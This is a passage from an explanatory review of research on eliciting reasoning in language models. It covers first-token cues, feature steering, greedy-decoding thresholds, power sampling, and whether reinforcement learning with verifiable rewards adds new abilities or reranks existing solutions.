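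Opening with "Okay" made responses more like reasoning traces, "To" made them more like textbook-style mathematics, and "Answer" made them more like short questions and answers. After "Okay", 97% of responses contained a phrase about checking the work, compared with 5% after "To". In the model trained on the renamed text, "Chicken" made responses about as similar to reasoning traces as "Okay" did.

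This method also helps explain why "Okay" stops working after the first two paragraphs. Wherever Wang and colleagues inserted it, the hidden states immediately became more like those of reasoning traces. When they inserted it at the start of the second paragraph, the share of similar states that came from traces was still 29 points higher 64 tokens later. When they inserted it at the start of the fourth, the difference after 64 tokens was only 3 points, within the margin of error. By the fourth paragraph, the text already written seems to affect the hidden states more than the cue does.

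However, similarity is weak evidence about causes. "Problem" moved the hidden states toward documents labelled as meta-reasoning, but its responses almost never reached a correct answer. Changing the hidden state and observing the effect is a more direct test.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero. The team gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions, asking once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. They looked for the features that differed most between the two requests at the first generated token, and kept those that improved the answers when the researchers increased them.

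They then asked for direct answers to the GSM8K test questions and amplified one feature, or a few, at the first token only. The rest of the response was generated normally.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, feature turned up | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% |
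| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% |

One small intervention at the start recovered most of the step-by-step prompt's benefit in five of the six models, and somewhat less in Gemma-3-12B. The responses were often much shorter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 83 tokens, compared with 234 for the step-by-step prompt. The Qwen models reasoned even though their prompt included a command not to.

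The feature doesn't just represent long, orderly writing. When He and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to restate the problem with words like "First" and "Next" but without calculating anything, the feature was less active than when they asked for a direct answer.

Their other test is harder to interpret. They suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B throughout its response to a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, but the responses stayed about as long as before. If the features only switched reasoning on, I would expect suppression to bring back short direct answers. Either some of the 25 features are part of the reasoning itself, or suppressing so many throughout the response damaged the model more generally.

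Turning up the feature didn't help much on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. He et al. suggest that GPQA depends less on multi-step reasoning. But Qwen3-4B's responses to the step-by-step prompt averaged 510 tokens, with very little variation, so many probably hit a length limit before reaching an answer.

All six models had training beyond next-token prediction, and they answered directly because they were prompted to. The results therefore don't show whether a base model has the same switch. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* gives a reason not to assume that one does. It identifies a direction in the hidden states that exists both in base models and in versions of them trained to reason. Pushing the state along this direction makes the reasoning models backtrack, meaning they abandon a line of thought and try another. It doesn't do this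 in the base models, which seem to represent something relevant to backtracking without having learned to act on it. So finding the right representation in a model is not enough to show that the behaviour can be triggered.

### When greedy decoding returns the short form

A model that has learned to write good solutions can still fail to produce them under greedy decoding if short answers were common enough in its training data. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) calculates exactly how common they must be, for a task simple enough to analyse.

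The input is a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_d$, each either 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A fraction $p$ of the training examples are long and give the running products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, and so on up to the answer. The rest are short and give only the answer.

The long form is easy to learn because each step multiplies just two numbers. The short form is very hard when the list is long, because changing any one number flips the answer, so a partial pattern is no help. A model trained on this mixture learns to write the long solutions correctly and can only guess the short ones. It also learns how often each form occurs. Sampled at a temperature of 1, it writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and guesses otherwise, so its accuracy is

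$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

Greedy decoding behaves differently, and the outcome depends on two tokens. Every long example begins with $x_1$. A short example begins with the answer, which the model can't predict, so it gives $x_1$ and $-x_1$ equal probability. The total probability of $x_1$ is therefore $(1+p)/2$, which is always more than half, so greedy decoding writes $x_1$.

The next choice is between stopping and going on. The model goes on if the response is a long one, which has probability $p$. It stops if the response is a short one that happened to start with $x_1$, which has probability $(1-p)/2$. Stopping is more likely when

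$$\frac{1-p}{2} > p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{1}{3}.$$

Suppose a quarter of the examples are long. The model writes $x_1$ with probability 0.625 and then stops with probability 0.6. Greedy decoding always returns this one-token guess, which is right half the time. Sampling gives a complete, correct solution a quarter of the time and the right answer 62.5% of the time.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model and found the same threshold, about one third, in transformers trained from scratch. On lists of 50 numbers, greedy decoding was still at chance after more than ten million training examples when a quarter of the examples were long, but the model quickly learned to solve the task when three quarters were long.

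This account doesn't require the model to misjudge how hard a question is. Next-token prediction rewards the model for matching its training text, whether or not that text leads to correct answers, and greedy decoding then shows only the most common form of answer. Wang and Zhou's conjecture is still relevant, since easy questions could be why short answers are so common. The same logic could explain why the instruction-tuned models that Ariel and colleagues tested often wrote long responses even when told not to, if those models were trained on enough worked solutions.

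The one-third threshold is specific to this task. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers, on examples with and without the working, the threshold was close to one half. This makes sense because only the short examples began with a special marker, so the first token determined which form the response would take, and the models produced the more common form.

For a real model, the threshold could be higher still, because worked solutions can begin in many ways. Suppose a model gives worked solutions a total probability of 60%, spread evenly over ten first tokens, and direct answers 40%, split evenly between two. Each first token of a direct answer then has a probability of 20%, and each first token of a worked solution has 6%. Greedy decoding would produce a direct answer, although most sampled responses would be worked solutions. The effect would be weaker or reversed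 for questions where direct answers vary more than the openings of worked solutions.

In a more realistic test, Tsilivis and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, with only 5% of the examples including the working. At first its responses were short and mostly wrong. Further training on the same mixture made them longer and more accurate, but accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on examples that all included the working. These results broadly agree with the theory, though Llama had already been trained on plenty of other mathematics.

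The multiplication experiments also include a case where the model lacked the ability. When the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the training examples showed working, the model did not learn to produce step-by-step solutions in any of three runs. With more favourable mixtures, some models learned to do so, and their accuracy under sampling jumped to roughly the share of step-by-step examples in the data. Accuracy under greedy decoding was close to zero in both cases, so they could be distinguished only by sampling.

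## Resampling whole responses

Greedy decoding and ordinary sampling both choose each token without evaluating the text that could follow. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a sampler that rewrites a response many times and tends to keep versions that are more probable as a whole. It needs no training or answer key, yet on several tests it brought models close to the accuracy of copies trained with reinforcement learning.

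This is surprising because Wang and Zhou did worse than greedy decoding when they chose the branch with the highest total probability. The two results are probably compatible, likely because most of Karan and Du's prompts already ask for reasoning.

### The power distribution

The sampler's target is the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete response to a power α above 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1:

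$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

At α = 4, the value Karan and Du settled on, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the most probable response.

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time, and the result is different. Suppose a model can open its response with A or B. A has probability 0.6 and six equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with A has probability 0.1. B has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. (These numbers are invented.)

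| Distribution | Opens with A | Opens with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 2% | 98% |

Low temperature makes A even more common because it weighs only the openings, 0.6⁴ against 0.4⁴. The power distribution weighs whole responses, so A gets 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006 and B gets 0.4⁴ = 0.0256. A gets less because its probability is spread over six continuations, while B has a single continuation. By Karan and Du's general formula, B would still beat A if B's probability were only 0.16 and the remaining 0.24 went to other openings.

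This is useful for reasoning if bad openings lead to scattered continuations and good ones lead to a few probable ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up model that adds 2 and 2. The model guesses 60% of the time, with 55% accuracy, and plans 40% of the time, with 95% accuracy. A temperature of 0.25 reduces planning to about 16%, while the power distribution raises it to 55%. Accuracy rises from 71% in the original model to 86% under the power distribution. The example depends on the convenient assumptions that guesses split almost evenly between two answers and that every response is four tokens long, so guesses gain no probability by being shorter.

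### Rewriting a response block by block

Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because the sum in its denominator runs over every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio of two probabilities, in which the sum cancels. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a random change to a sample and accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the samples follow the target distribution in the long run.

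Their version builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the response by one block, sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block at the same temperature.
3. Accept or reject the rewritten version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then start the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

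If $y$ is the current text, $y'$ is the rewritten one and $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$, the sampler accepts with probability

$$A = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y' \mid x)^\alpha \; q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha \; q(y' \mid y)}\right).$$

The $p$ terms favour the more probable text, and the $q$ terms correct for the model proposing some texts more often than others.

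With proposals at a temperature of 1/α, this fraction simplifies to the product of the $Z_t$ values over the new passage, divided by the same product over the old one. Here $Z_t$ is the sum of all next-token probabilities at position $t$, each raised to the power α. It equals 1 when the model is certain of the next token and falls as the model becomes less certain. The sampler therefore tends to keep passages in which the model's total uncertainty was lower.

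In the two-opening example, $Z_t$ is 6 × (1/6)⁴ = 1/216 after A and 1 after B. The sampler always accepts a move from A to B, but accepts a move from B to A with probability 1/216. Enough rewrites would bring B's share to 98%. But the model proposes B only 16% of the time, so ten rewrites bring B's share to only about 85%, even if every rewrite restarts from the first token. A real response has hundreds of tokens, and most rewrites leave the opening unchanged.

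Karan and Du estimate that, with all this rewriting, a response of 679 tokens, their average on MATH-500, requires generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Their formula is an approximation for long texts, and adding up the four blocks gives about 14 times as many. This multiple also rises with length, to about 40 for a response that reaches the limit.

### Results against reinforcement learning

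Karan and Du compared their sampler with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran GRPO on the MATH training problems. Two of their models are base models from the Qwen2.5 family. They also call Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct a base model, although it is instruction-tuned. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
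|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
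| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500, which resembles GRPO's training problems, and beat it on programming, which is unlike them. Power sampling's large margin over GRPO for Phi on HumanEval is less impressive, because GRPO had made that model worse.

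Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 25.2-point gain on MATH-500 came from lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25, which added 19.4 points and required no extra compute. Rewriting added the other 5.8.

One MATH-500 problem asks for the number from 0 to 17 that leaves the same remainder as −11213141 when divided by 18. The response from power sampling divided 11213141 by 18, got a remainder of 5, and correctly answered 13. The GRPO model's response added the digits, a shortcut that works for 9 but not for 18, and answered 4. Both responses are fluent chains of thought, so the difference in this case is the quality of the reasoning.

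Power sampling also kept responses more varied than GRPO did. With several attempts per problem, it solved more of MATH-500 than the GRPO model, and with many attempts it solved about as many problems as the original model. Ji and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each of 100 problems eight times and measured how often its answers were duplicates. The duplicate rate was 58.3% at low temperature, 62.5% with their own version of power sampling and 83.3% after GRPO.

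### Why it doesn't just pick the short answer

On the plain version of the apples question, the power distribution would make reasoning even less likely. In that invented example, the response "5" has probability 0.495 and all the reasoned responses together have 0.05. Even if that 0.05 belonged to a single text, raising both probabilities to the fourth power would make the direct answer about 9,600 times as likely as reasoning, up from about 10 times. Many different wordings share the 0.05, which lowers their combined weight further. If the sampler had reached "5" and then proposed the 41-token solution, it would accept that solution less than once in ten million tries.

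Karan and Du's method produced slightly longer responses on MATH-500 than the original model did, averaging 679 tokens instead of 600, even though a method that favours probable responses ought to suppress reasoning.

The prompts can explain this. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them in an appendix. The MATH-500 prompt ends with "Please reason step by step", and the GPQA prompt includes an instruction to think step by step before answering. The HumanEval prompt has no such instruction, but it requires a program, so the model can't reply with a single number. Direct answers are therefore probably rare among the candidates, and the sampler mostly compares worked solutions with each other, whereas Wang and Zhou, ranking by total probability, had to compare worked solutions with bare answers.

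This explanation is an inference, since Karan and Du did not try their sampler on plain questions. But an experiment by Talwar and colleagues supports it. They used reinforcement learning to train models to produce the power distribution directly, with the log-probability that the original model gives a response as the reward. With the right penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible result of this training is exactly the power distribution. On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the training collapsed into responses that were far too short, and Talwar and colleagues report no score for it. The instruction-tuned version did not collapse. They suggest this is because instruction tuning more firmly establishes how long a model's responses should be.

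Their simpler experiments with the base model show a milder form of the same problem. They sampled several responses at low temperature and kept one. Keeping the response with the highest total probability scored 62.6% on MATH-500, slightly below the 63.1% for a single sample. Keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored 67.2%.

Karan and Du's sampler may therefore work on base models partly because it never gets close to its target. Talwar and colleagues make this argument about such samplers in general.

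### Faster versions

Ji and colleagues, mostly at Huawei, found a way to avoid the repeated rewriting. They proved that the power distribution's probability for the next token $v$ is proportional to

$$p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha \; \zeta_t(v), \qquad \zeta_t(v) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, y_{<t}, v)^\alpha,$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $z$ ranges over everything that could follow $v$. The first factor is ordinary low-temperature sampling. The factor ζ measures how concentrated the possible continuations are. In the two-opening example, ζ is 1/216 for A and 1 for B, which is enough to reverse the preference for A.

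Their sampler estimates ζ by generating eight trial continuations for each of eight candidates. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. Accuracy was 75.8%, slightly higher than with Karan and Du's sampler. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 73.8% for Karan and Du's sampler and 68.2% for low-temperature sampling.

The sampler raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 36.2% to 46.4%, but it raised the score of a version already trained with reinforcement learning (GRPO) only from 49.2% to 50.2%. One would expect this if the training had already produced much of the same improvement.

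Guo and colleagues kept the rewriting but changed where it starts. Karan and Du's procedure picks the starting point uniformly at random, so many rewrites begin where the next token is nearly certain and reproduce the same text. Guo and colleagues skip blocks in which the next token is never very uncertain, start the remaining rewrites near high-entropy tokens, and draw five candidates each time. Their fastest setting ran 12.6 times as fast as the original procedure on HumanEval. On MATH-500, the settings they recommend were 1.1 to 3.8 times as fast.

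They also repeated the original procedure with eight random seeds, which estimates its accuracy more reliably than Karan and Du's single runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 72.1% on MATH-500, 55.1% on HumanEval and 33.9% on GPQA. All three are below the published figures, and the GPQA score is also below the 35.3% that Karan and Du reported for low temperature alone. GPQA scores varied by about four points between runs, so the original gain on that test could easily be due to chance.

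Guo and colleagues' method averaged 73.8% on MATH-500 when rewriting was limited to the current block, compared with 72.1% when positions within the block were chosen at random. This agrees with the earlier evidence that alternative solutions tend to separate at uncertain tokens, but the benefit is small, at 1.7 points.

### Search or sampling?

Talwar and colleagues concluded that these samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Over 400 steps at high α, the Metropolis-Hastings procedure got stuck on a probable response and accepted almost only rewrites that were even more probable. Ji and colleagues' estimate of ζ has a different weakness. The trial continuations are hundreds of tokens long, and their probabilities differ so much that the most probable one determines the whole average.

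The third method, Power-SMC, develops many partial responses in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones. Of 64 partial responses, only about eight still carried meaningful weight after 64 tokens. By the end, the remaining responses came from only six distinct beginnings.

If these methods are searching for probable text, a cruder search should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues sampled 16 responses in parallel at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, they kept the four most probable responses and copied them to get back to 16. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

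| Model | Temperature 0.25 | Power-SMC | Keep and copy the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63.1% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 75.4% | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 41.7% | 46.6% | 45.6% |

The crude search recovered nearly all of the gain. It scored about two to three points lower than Power-SMC on GPQA, but Power-SMC was hardly better than low temperature there. The comparison doesn't include accuracy figures for Karan and Du's sampler, so the evidence against that sampler comes from its behaviour over the 400 steps.

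Approximating the power distribution more closely did help one model. Training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B towards that distribution raised its score to 78.4% on MATH-500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA, the best results for that model. Phi scored 43.6% on MATH-500 after the same training, lower than with Power-SMC. So a close approximation is neither necessary for the gains nor enough to guarantee them.

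### Smaller gains, and none on hard problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compares Karan and Du's sampler with a stronger baseline, sampling at a temperature of 0.6, and averages over eight runs. On MATH-500, the gains were 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B, 2.6 for Qwen3-8B and 3.5 for Llama-3.2-3B, all base models prompted to reason step by step.

Power sampling mostly made Qwen3-4B more reliable on problems it could already solve. With ordinary sampling, at least one of eight responses was correct on 408 of the 500 problems, compared with 400 for power sampling. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and it missed ten that ordinary sampling solved.

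Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME, the harder competition. On the 2025 problems, Qwen3-4B scored 13.8% with power sampling, 9.6% with ordinary sampling and 13.3% with greedy decoding. On the 2024 problems, it scored 9.6%, 10.0% and 16.7% respectively. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with power sampling than with ordinary sampling in both years. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is an expected failure of this method, because a model that has started to repeat itself assigns very high probability to the next token.

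A formula from Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, helps to explain why the gains depend on the problem. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \operatorname{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y),\, \log p(y \mid x)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which expected accuracy changes as α increases. The right side is positive only if correct responses to that question tend to be more probable than incorrect ones.

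Zenn and Geiping tested whether more probable responses are more likely to be correct, using Qwen and Olmo models and six benchmarks. Across the questions in a test, they usually were, and on MATH-500 the relationship was very strong. But that may only mean that the model is more certain on easy questions. A sampler has to choose between repeated responses to the same question, and among those the relationship was often weak and could be positive or negative. It was stronger where the model was already fairly accurate, which would explain modest gains on MATH-500 and none on AIME.

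The memorisation that Wu and colleagues found could also contribute to the Qwen2.5 results on MATH-500, since a memorised solution is likely to have a high probability as a whole.

Sharpening can even hurt when several responses are combined by majority vote. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), Yang, Sun and Ma show that the power distribution can raise the total probability of correct responses but raise the probability of the most common wrong answer even more. In an invented example, four correct solutions have probability 0.1 each, two solutions with the same wrong answer have 0.15 each, and thirty other wrong responses have 0.01 each. A majority vote over many samples picks the correct answer, by 40% to 30%. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling raises the correct answer to 45%, so a single sample is more likely to be right. But the common wrong answer rises to 51% and wins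 the vote. Yang, Sun and Ma add that the same α changes some problems' distributions much more than others', so no single α suits a whole test.

Majority voting without any sharpening is also a strong competitor. Ji and colleagues report that self-consistency with 16 responses scored 78.9% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This beat both versions of power sampling and roughly matched GRPO, using about as much compute as Karan and Du's sampler. Power sampling did better than voting in most of Ji and colleagues' other comparisons, and it can be used when responses have no short final answer to count.

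On problems of moderate difficulty, a search that never sees the correct answers still scores a few points higher than sampling at a well-chosen temperature. This is evidence of hidden ability, but of a different kind from Wang and Zhou's. The search made reasoning somewhat more reliable in models that were already reasoning, while Wang and Zhou's models often skipped the reasoning.

The gain is also too small to support the claim that sampling can replace reinforcement learning. Karan and Du's figures for the two Qwen models imply that power sampling recovers 60% to 70% of GRPO's improvement on MATH-500 when both gains are measured from sampling at a temperature of 0.25. With Guo and colleagues' eight-run average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that model's share falls to about a third. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, where the reinforcement learning used a different training set and allowed longer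 responses, the share was 18% to 27%.

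## What reinforcement learning changes

Power sampling recovers only part of the accuracy that a model gains from reinforcement learning. The rest could come from new abilities, or from existing solutions that training moves further up the ranking than power sampling can.

The training method itself gives some reason to expect a change of ranking. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to each training problem, and a program marks each one 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The GRPO algorithm compares each mark $r_i$ with the others in its group:

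$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if its $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every response in the group is wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will produce a correct response in only about 8% of groups of eight. So RLVR mostly reinforces solutions that the model can already reach. The model might still gain new abilities by combining skills it practises on easier problems to solve harder ones.

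### Giving the base model more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with their trained versions by giving both many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. The trained model should keep its lead however large k gets if training adds abilities, but the base model should catch up if training only makes existing solutions more likely.

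The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six maths tests. The number of responses drawn per problem, k, went up to 1,024. The models trained with reinforcement learning led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a test with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong results on AIME started nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 problems but lost their lead as k increased. Programming and visual maths showed the same pattern, although the models used there had already received other training before reinforcement learning.

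The most detailed figures are for Qwen2.5-7B. Yue and colleagues trained it on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, one response | Omni-MATH, any of 256 | MATH-500, one response | MATH-500, any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
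| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled single-response accuracy on Omni-MATH, but the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Most of that fall came after step 150, when the model had already made most of its gain in accuracy.

The table also shows that the base model doesn't always overtake the trained versions as k increases. Yue and colleagues trained the same model with five other algorithms, and all six trained versions were slightly ahead of it on MATH-500 at k = 256. On the Omni-MATH test problems, some were slightly ahead and others slightly behind. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's headline: a large lead at k = 1 mostly disappears by k = 256, and long training on a small set of problems can reduce the number of problems a model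 can solve.

The base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

Pass@k can detect a new ability when a model has gained one. Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it scored well above the base model at every k. The results for reinforcement learning are therefore harder to dismiss as a weakness of the measure.

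Their other evidence is less convincing. To test whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, they computed the perplexity of those solutions under the base model, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On two AIME problems, it was about as low as for the base model's own more predictable solutions. Two problems is a very small sample, and perplexity can be low even when a few tokens are very unlikely. Suppose ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution have probability 0.01 and the rest have 0.9. The perplexity is 1.16, hardly above the 1.11 it would be if every token had 0.9, but the base model is more than 10¹⁹ times less likely to write that exact solution than if every token had 0.9.

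### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once on 23% of the problems with 256 attempts per problem, and on 64% with 1,024. A real model could do better than random guessing, since partly solving a problem narrows down the possible answers.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the correct responses to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally guess without any working. The base model had a sound chain for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

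One of the AIME solutions they present as correct shows how hard such judgments are. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four listed items. The base model uses a correct formula, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel out, giving the correct answer, 73.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that cases like this inflate the base model's score. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual pass@k formula but counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning, on up to 1,024 responses per problem. Because there were too many solutions to check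 by hand, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and the easier AMC23 competition, and absent on Minerva.

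This is the best evidence against the view that training only reorders solutions, since the earlier hand checks covered too few AIME problems to reveal such a gap. The evidence depends on the judge, which Wen and colleagues found fairly reliable when they read some of its harder decisions. The trained model also scored well even when a chain had to pass every check. But a chain had to be complete as well as accurate to count as correct, so a base model that skips steps could lose credit for reasoning a human would accept.

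Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for final answers can improve the reasoning. Suppose a sound chain leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and a flawed one with a lower probability $\beta$. If a fraction $p$ of the chains are sound and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the marks, then in a large group the average values of $A_i$ are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{for sound chains and} \ \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{for flawed ones.}$$

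With $\alpha$ = 0.9, $\beta$ = 0.1 and $p$ = 0.2, for example, these values are about 1.46 and −0.36, so training favours sound chains even though no one checks them. The argument applies only to training problems and to models that already write some sound chains. It therefore explains how sound reasoning rises in the ranking, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, a substantial share of the model's responses still contained flawed reasoning, even though it answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time.

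### Leaked problems and longer training

If test problems leaked into the pretraining data, some of the base model's successes at large k could be recall. This is a concern for the Qwen2.5 models because Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete many MATH-500 problems word for word. Programming tests help address both this objection and the one about luck. A program has to pass every unit test, which is nearly impossible by guessing, and Yue and colleagues used LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to January 2025. The base models still caught up with the RL-trained models on these problems. Luck and leaks therefore probably don't explain the whole pattern, though they could explain much of it on AIME and MATH-500.

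Other teams have reported contrary results. According to Wen and colleagues, the AceReason-Nemotron team trained a model on maths and programming and found statistically significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, including a persistent lead on a later version of LiveCodeBench. Wen and colleagues also describe ProRL, which trained for much longer than usual. The ProRL team reported new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject and stopped before the model could explore enough.

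In Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH run, coverage kept falling as training went on, so more training steps alone are not enough. But that run reused 2,000 problems from a single subject, so it doesn't test what ProRL proposes. Yuan and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. Composition would be a real extension of a model's abilities even if every component skill came from pretraining. The dispute continued into 2026 with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, whose title is an answer to Yue and colleagues' question.

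### What happens to the first tokens

Wang and colleagues examined which tokens training changes, which pass@k does not show. They trained Olmo and Qwen3 base models with GRPO for 300 steps on the MATH training problems. The probability that Olmo-3-7B opens with its "Okay" cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability that Qwen3-14B opens with "Alright" rose from 0.04 to 0.58. They then gave the base and trained versions the same text and compared their next-token predictions at each position. The predictions differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that.

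In another experiment with Olmo-3-7B, one version of the model started a response and the other finished it. The first version wrote up to the first blank line, plus two more tokens.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

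The base model did at least as well as the trained model when it continued from the trained model's opening. The trained model gained almost nothing when it continued from the base model's opening, but this second result is a little less informative than it looks. The base model often writes a short answer with no blank line, which presumably left the trained model little or nothing to write.

In another test of this idea, Wang and colleagues started every training response with the cue, so that training could improve only what came after it. Accuracy began at the level ordinary training reached after about 100 steps for Olmo-3-7B and 50 for Qwen3-14B, then rose very little.

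The gains also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used in its training, Qwen3-14B improved on MATH-500 from 72.2% to about 87%. With a differently worded request for step-by-step solutions, it improved only from 55.3% to 58.3%. A real improvement in mathematical ability should have carried over better to the second prompt.

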